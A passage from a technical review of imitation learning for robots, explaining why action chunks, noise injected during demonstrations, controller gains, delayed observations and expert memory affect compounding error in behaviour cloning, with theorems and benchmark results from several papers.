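The exponential lower bounds apply to learners trained only on ordinary demonstrations, and in stable environments only to those that return simple policies. Robotics groups often depart from these conditions by using policies that output an *action chunk*, a sequence of actions predicted from one observation and executed without observing again. Some groups also add noise to the expert's actions while recording demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, proves that action chunks prevent exponential error growth in stable environments and that added noise can prevent it in unstable ones.

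### A borrowed rate for the on-expert error

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues measure the on-expert error as the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's actions, summed over a run from the same source as the demonstrations. Their trajectory error sums the squared distances between the states and actions in the learner's run and those in the expert's, capped at 1 per step. The trajectory error bounds the execution error for any cost that changes gradually with the state and action.

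Their theorems bound the trajectory error by the usual product of an amplification factor and the on-expert error. The proofs establish only the factor and assume that the on-expert error shrinks at a standard rate of n^(−α), where n is the number of demonstrations and α is between 0 and 1. A set of policies with a fixed number of parameters typically has α = 1, and more flexible sets have smaller values. Ten times as many demonstrations cut the on-expert error to a tenth if α = 1 and to about a third if α = 0.5, with the same amplification factor in both cases.

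Under the assumption, as an appendix explains, the demonstrations are independent runs from one distribution, and the on-expert error is measured on fresh runs from it. Behaviour cloning with squared error is the usual example, but the assumption allows any algorithm with such a rate. The rate is stated in terms of the number of demonstrations, not their length, although longer ones may also reduce the error, as they did in the bound for linear systems. For the error to fall to zero, the problem must also be realisable and training must find a good policy.

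### Why chunks keep the learner stable

While a learner executes a chunk of actions without observing the state, it can't overreact to deviations. In the earlier lane-keeping example with a stable environment and an unstable learner, a car that nobody steers drifts back to the centre, with its deviation s multiplied by 0.9 at each step. The learner adds 0.2 × s to the car's next position, so the deviation is instead multiplied by 1.1 at each step.

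Now suppose the learner plans k actions ahead. To do this, it has to predict where the car will go, and it wrongly expects the deviation to halve at every step. If s is the deviation it last observed, it plans to add 0.2 × s, then 0.1 × s, then 0.05 × s and so on. Each chunk then multiplies the true deviation by 1.5 × 0.9^k − 0.5^(k+1).

| Steps per chunk | Multiplier per chunk | Deviation after 48 steps, starting from 1 cm |
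|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 97 cm |
| 2 | 1.09 | 7.9 cm |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 cm |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.07 cm |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.02 cm |

The learner still steers the wrong way and has a wrong model of the car, but longer chunks give the environment more time to correct the deviation before the learner reacts to it again.

The theorem assumes that the environment is stable without any feedback and that no candidate policy changes too abruptly with the state. Each candidate also comes with a model of the environment, possibly wrong, in which the policy would be stable. If the chunks are long enough, the learner is stable in the real environment too, and the trajectory error is at most a constant times the on-expert error, however long the task is. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability and smoothness constants. In the lane example, four steps are enough because 1.5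 × 0.9⁴ is just below 1, and the learner would need 26 steps if the 1.5 were 15.

The multiplier depends on how many actions the learner executes before it observes again. If it predicts 16 actions but executes only the first, the multiplier is still 1.1.

Chunks also change the prediction problem, so a borrowed rate proved for single-step policies does not automatically carry over. With six controls and 16 steps, the policy outputs 96 numbers instead of six, and it predicts the last action from a state 15 steps old. The theorem's environment is deterministic, so the old state determines everything a memoryless expert will do. With random disturbances, it would not, and the on-expert error of a chunked policy could stay above zero. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues expect the extra statistical cost to be negligible, because the necessary chunks are short and the paired model limits which sequences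 a policy can output, but they do not prove this.

### Noise for unstable environments

In an unstable environment, errors can grow while the learner isn't looking, so chunks may do harm. No algorithm can avoid exponential growth there in the worst case if it has only ordinary demonstrations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues therefore change the data:

1. The expert gives half of the demonstrations as usual.
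2. During the other half, software adds a random push of size up to σ to each action before the system carries it out.
3. The data record the states that result and the actions the expert intended, without the pushes.
4. Behaviour cloning trains a single-step policy on all the demonstrations.

This is a simpler version of DART, with noise of a fixed size, so the expert can record everything in one session.

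The noisy runs show how the expert responds to small deviations from its usual path. Suppose the learner's action is off by 0.001 on the path and by 0.001 at a point 0.1 away. If both policies are nearly linear between these points, the learner's response is off by at most 0.002/0.1 = 0.02 per unit of deviation. In the example used for *TaSIL*, which used the expert's derivatives for the same purpose, this response error had to be below 0.1. With noise of 0.01, the same action errors would allow a response error of 0.2, which is above that limit. More noise therefore helps until the curvature of the policies or the dynamics begins to matter.

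Noise also moves the system in the same directions as the learner's mistakes do, because both act through the controls. If a steering error moves a car sideways but hardly makes it lean, the noisy runs will contain few examples of recovering from a lean, but the learner will seldom need them. The guarantee therefore doesn't require data that vary in every direction, unlike the earlier guarantee for well-spread demonstrations.

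For smooth policies and dynamics, and an expert that keeps the system stable, the bound is

trajectory error ≤ c × (H/σ²) × on-expert error on the mixture

where c does not depend on H. Since σ can stay the same size as the on-expert error falls, the factor is linear in H. If large prediction errors are also rare enough, a sharper bound applies:

trajectory error ≤ c × on-expert error on ordinary runs + c × (H/σ⁴) × (on-expert error on the mixture)²

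The horizon now multiplies only a squared error, which shrinks faster than the error itself. With H = 300, σ = 0.5 and constants set to 1, the second term is smaller than the mixture error when that error is below about 0.0002.

The ordinary half of the demonstrations is necessary because the noisy half can miss the expert's own path. Suppose the next state is s + u and the expert sets u = −s, which brings the system to zero in one step. In a noisy run, a random push is added to the control, so the next state equals the push. When there are many controls, the push almost always has a length close to σ, so the noisy runs surround zero without reaching it. A policy can match the expert everywhere except near zero and still fit these runs perfectly. When it acts without noise, it goes to zero and makes a mistake there that a single ordinary demonstration would have exposed.

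Here the borrowed rate has to hold for the mixture of ordinary and noisy runs. The learner must fit the expert's response in a band around the path, which may take more data than fitting it on the path alone, and a small network may be able to represent the response on the path but not throughout the band. Because ordinary runs make up half of the mixture, the error on them is at most twice the mixture error. Estimating the borrowed term from held-out data requires holding out noisy runs as well.

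### Tool Hang, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues tested action chunks on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires hanging up a tool precisely. Because human demonstrators may pause or remember things that a policy can't see, the researchers used a trained network that acted deterministically on the full state instead. The learners also saw the full state, and trained on 50 or 100 successful runs. Executing several actions in a row from each prediction, instead of one, raised the success rate a lot, however many actions the network had learned to predict. Learning to predict longer sequences helped less. Success fell again when the chunks became very long (32 actions last about a second and a half).

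The actions in Tool Hang are target positions for a fast built-in controller. With that controller counted as part of the environment, the environment is stable, as the theorem requires. The simulated runner HalfCheetah has no such controller, and executing actions in chunks ruined its performance.

With enough noise, behaviour cloning on HalfCheetah scored about as well as DAgger and DART, which used the same number of demonstrations but collected them over five rounds. The largest noise shifted each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. This noise improved performance when the data recorded the intended actions, but imitation failed badly when the data recorded the disturbed ones. The share of ordinary runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones, which is consistent with the sharper bound.

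Adding noise also helped reliably on the simulated Humanoid, where DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues attribute this to the poor runs of DAgger's early policies and to DART's aggressive adjustment of the noise. Too much noise makes the humanoid fall over, so they capped it at a level where the expert still completed about 80% of the available steps.

Every expert in these tests was a network that could act at any noise level. According to the paper, adding equal noise to every control may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. How much repeated rounds of expert feedback would add remains an open question.

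### Controller gains

The built-in controller also determines how far a wrong action moves the robot. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses the usual design, in which the policy outputs a target position and the controller computes

torque = K_p × (target − position) − K_d × velocity

plus a correction for gravity. The gain K_p sets the stiffness, or how hard the controller pulls towards the target, and K_d sets the damping, which resists movement. Bronars and colleagues had found that low stiffness and high damping made cloned policies more successful even though their validation loss was higher. Seo turns their explanation into a bound on the probability of failure.

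For a single joint with independent random errors in the target, the variance of the position error settles at a value proportional to K_p/(2K_d), where K_p is the stiffness and K_d is the damping. Stiffness multiplies the variance of the target errors by K_p², while the pull towards the target and the damping together divide it by 2K_pK_d. Doubling the stiffness therefore doubles the variance of the position error, and doubling the damping halves it. In a simulation with the same action errors throughout, 1% of runs strayed too far with low stiffness and high damping, compared with 75% with high stiffness and low damping.

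For a robot with d joints that fails if its position error reaches r, the bound is

probability of failure ≤ 2d(H + 1) × exp(−r²/(2dΓ(V + g)))

Here Γ is the controller's amplification of action errors, V is the validation loss and g allows for the difference between a finite validation set and the true error. Halving V does not help if the new gains triple Γ. Seo confirmed this with networks trained to pick up a can in simulation, using the same expert movements for all four controllers:

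| Stiffness | Damping | Validation loss | Runs that strayed too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0.679 | 0% |
| High | High | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Low | Low | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| High | Low | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The controller with the lowest validation loss had by far the highest failure rate. Seo estimated the amplification by giving each trained policy a small push and measuring the largest deviation that followed. Multiplying the square of that deviation by the prediction error on states from the robot's own runs ranked the four controllers correctly.

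Gains also change the prediction problem. With half the stiffness, the target has to be twice as far from the current position to produce the same torque, so the policy must predict larger numbers. This fits the higher losses in the low-stiffness rows.

In the bound, Γ multiplies the prediction error on states that the robot reaches by itself. Seo replaces that error with V + g, citing a standard generalisation argument, which works only if the validation states come from the same distribution as the robot's states. Validation states ordinarily come from the expert, so the bound assumes that covariate shift hasn't increased the prediction error. The can experiment avoids this assumption by measuring the error on the robot's own states.

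### Acting on old observations

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots need to carry out whole chunks. They compared chunking with *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it does not shorten the task's effective horizon.

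The same trained network can act in either way. If it has learned to predict 20 actions, the robot can carry out ten in a row before taking a new observation, or it can make a new prediction at every step and always execute the action meant for five steps after the observation. The main tests used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, which includes Tool Hang. The table shows success rates for the best chunk length or delay.

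| Method | Libero-90 | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, current observation | 68.9% | 69.0% | 3.3% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 85.4% | 12.6% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 80.8% | 7.9% | 51.6% |
| Random delay at each step | 93.6% | 82.4% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Chunks from several networks | 94.1% | 88.3% | 41.5% | 87.6% |

On Libero-90, delayed policies did better than chunks, so a shorter effective horizon can't explain the advantage of chunks there. One reason delays help is that human demonstrators have memory. On held-out demonstrations, the network predicted an action best from the observation ten steps (half a second) earlier. If the demonstrators had reacted only to the current observation, an older one could not have carried more information about the action.

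In one task, demonstrators moved the gripper to a drawer handle, paused for several steps and then pulled the drawer open. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current image alone doesn't show whether to wait or pull. A policy with a long enough delay can still use the approach to the handle to time the pull. On one held-out demonstration, the two kinds of policy had similar prediction errors except around the pause, where the single-step policy's error was much larger.

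Old observations can also reduce compounding. Lazzati and colleagues analyse deterministic tasks in which the gap between two runs grows by at most the difference between their actions, and a policy's action changes by at most one unit per unit of state. Let ε be the learner's prediction error in the expert's states. If the learner reacts to the current state, its action can differ from the expert's by the current gap plus ε. The gap can therefore double at every step, and in the worst case the loss in performance is of order

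2^H × ε

Within a chunk of k steps, all the actions depend on the gap at the start. Each step can add that gap once more, so by the end of the chunk it may be k + 1 times as large. Over the H/k chunks of a run, the loss is at most of order

(k + 1)^(H/k) × ε

A delay of k steps has the same bound, because the learner reacts to an earlier state, when the gap was smaller. For H = 100, the multiplier is about 10³⁰ with single steps, 26 billion with k = 10 and 2,601 with k = 50, so the bound becomes useful only when a chunk covers a large part of the task. The theorem in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* gives a constant multiplier because it assumes an environment that makes separate runs converge. When actions are absolute target positions that the robot reaches almost at once, Lazzati and colleagues get smaller factors, of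 order H² for single steps and H²/k for chunks or delays.

The success of delays is consistent with the stability explanation. Chunking keeps the learner from reacting too often, while the delay in the lane example makes it react more weakly. The learner's predicted deviation halves at each step, so its planned reaction to a state four steps old is only 0.0125 × s. If it acts with that delay at every step, the deviation eventually shrinks by about 8% per step.

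The ε in these bounds also changes with the method, because predicting an action from an old observation differs from predicting it from a new one. For a memoryless expert in an environment with random disturbances, the old observation would be less informative, and the larger ε could offset part of the benefit of the smaller multiplier. With the human demonstrations in Libero-90, both ε and the multiplier were smaller.

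### Chunks as ensembles

On Tool Hang, fixed delays reached 51.6%, against 75.2% for chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an *implicit ensemble*. An ensemble combines several predictors whose errors differ, so that some of the errors cancel. A network trained on chunks of 20 actions learns 20 predictors for each action, each using a different observation. The robot uses many of these predictors in turn as it works through its chunks, whereas a fixed delay uses only one.

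To test this, they chose a new random delay at every step, so the robot no longer carried out an unbroken sequence of actions from one observation. Its success rate on Tool Hang still rose to 71.8%. The results were similar on three tasks with a real arm, using 50 demonstrations and 50 test runs per method. Delayed policies beat single-step execution, and random delays did at least as well as chunks.

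Such an effect would reduce the on-expert error, whereas the theorem about stable environments concerns only how much that error is amplified. On held-out Robomimic demonstrations, averaging the predictions from different observations reduced the error almost to the level of several separately trained networks. But when the robot acted on these averages, it succeeded in only 42.2% of Tool Hang runs, fewer than with a single fixed delay, so better average prediction can't fully explain why random delays work. Averaging may blend actions that belong to different movements, such as waiting and pulling, whereas with a random choice the robot carries out one or the other.

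Combining several separately trained networks worked better than ordinary chunking in every test, with the largest improvement on the Transport task. This is good evidence that ensembles help, but weaker evidence that chunking works for the same reason.

The results also depend on how often the robot acts. Most of the tests used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as action chunking, but they improved significantly when Lazzati and colleagues treated every five actions as one. People probably revise their movements only a few times a second, so at high rates several consecutive actions belong to a single decision.

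### Experts who remember

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied the expert's memory directly. Their policies always predicted 15 actions from the two latest images of the scene, and the researchers changed only how many of these the robot carried out before looking again.

In the main task, a simulated arm picks up a table leg and screws it into the table top. One scripted expert chose its actions based on the current and previous states, which the learner could also see. A second version had hidden habits modelled on human behaviour. It waited for up to 16 steps and sometimes lined up the leg several times before inserting it. With 200 demonstrations from the first expert, the learner did best when it observed the state again after every action. With the habits added, it did best with chunks of intermediate length, as it did with human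 demonstrations. The same difference between human experts and experts without memory appeared in three other simulated tasks.

As with the drawer and Cowling's resting arm, the latest images of a pause don't show when the pause should end. The problem is misspecified for a policy that receives only those images, so more demonstrations won't help, but a chunk that starts just before the pause and covers all of it can reproduce it exactly.

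Zeng and colleagues applied methods that should reduce compounding error to see how much it contributed to the need for long chunks. If compounding error were the main reason for long chunks, shorter chunks should have become preferable with these methods.

- With only 100 demonstrations, the learner did best with chunks of four even when the expert had no hidden habits. Increasing the number from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best length only slightly.
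- Three rounds of HG-DAgger, each with 40 human-prompted corrections by the scripted expert, shifted the results slightly towards shorter chunks for the expert without habits. They made no noticeable difference for the other expert, whose corrections contained the same pauses and repetitions.
- Adding noise to the demonstrations of the expert with habits sometimes raised success but did not clearly favour shorter chunks. The researchers don't regard this as a clean test, because the noise also made the expert's intentions harder to infer.

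They conclude that the expert's dependence on its past usually matters more than compounding error, except when demonstrations are scarce. They tested the methods for reducing compounding error on only one task, so this ranking may not hold on others.

A policy that sees more of the past should need chunks less, and it did. With 16 or 20 images of context and 200 human demonstrations, the learner did best when it carried out only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with habits, the best policy with a long context succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best one with two images. On a real robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, the success rates were:

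| Images of context | 2 actions at a time | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

Each number comes from only 20 runs, so the differences between neighbouring cells may be due to chance. The reversal between the first two rows is more convincing, and it also appeared when the robot had to slide a slip of paper into a small plastic bag. The decline at 12 images suggests that the added difficulty of learning the policy eventually outweighs the benefit of extra context.

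### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree about Tool Hang. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that chunks helped there even though their expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The learners had only 50 or 100 demonstrations, which makes compounding errors worse. The expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs might have made it look as if it had a memory. The small amount of data is a plausible reason, since chunks also worked better when learners had 100 demonstrations from Zeng and colleagues' own expert without habits. The selection of successful runs is a less plausible reason, because if the expert was deterministic, discarding its failures changed which states appeared in the data but not the action in any of those states.

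Lazzati and colleagues found that, across the Libero-90 tasks, the benefit of chunks had little to do with how much an older observation improved prediction, which seems to count against memory as the explanation. However, their measure averages over the whole demonstration, and a pause may last only a few steps. A policy can predict almost every action correctly and still never start moving, like the copycat car at the red light. Each of these tasks also had only 50 demonstrations of its own, so errors may have compounded more than in the furniture task.

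They also disagree about giving policies a longer history. Lazzati and colleagues say that such policies usually perform very poorly and blame the amount of data needed to learn from so many inputs. Zeng and colleagues used more demonstrations per task and, in most of their experiments, a network designed for long histories, but in one simulated pushing task performance still fell substantially as the history grew. They tentatively attribute this to the causal confusion described earlier.

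The evidence for the stability explanation is strongest when the expert has no memory, demonstrations are few and a built-in controller keeps the robot stable. For human demonstrations, the expert's memory is probably the larger reason for using chunks, at least with a few hundred demonstrations or more. The ensemble effect is harder to judge because Lazzati and colleagues tested it only on human demonstrations, where random delays may have helped partly by getting the robot out of pauses. Repeating the random-delay test with a memoryless expert and several data sizes would help separate these effects.
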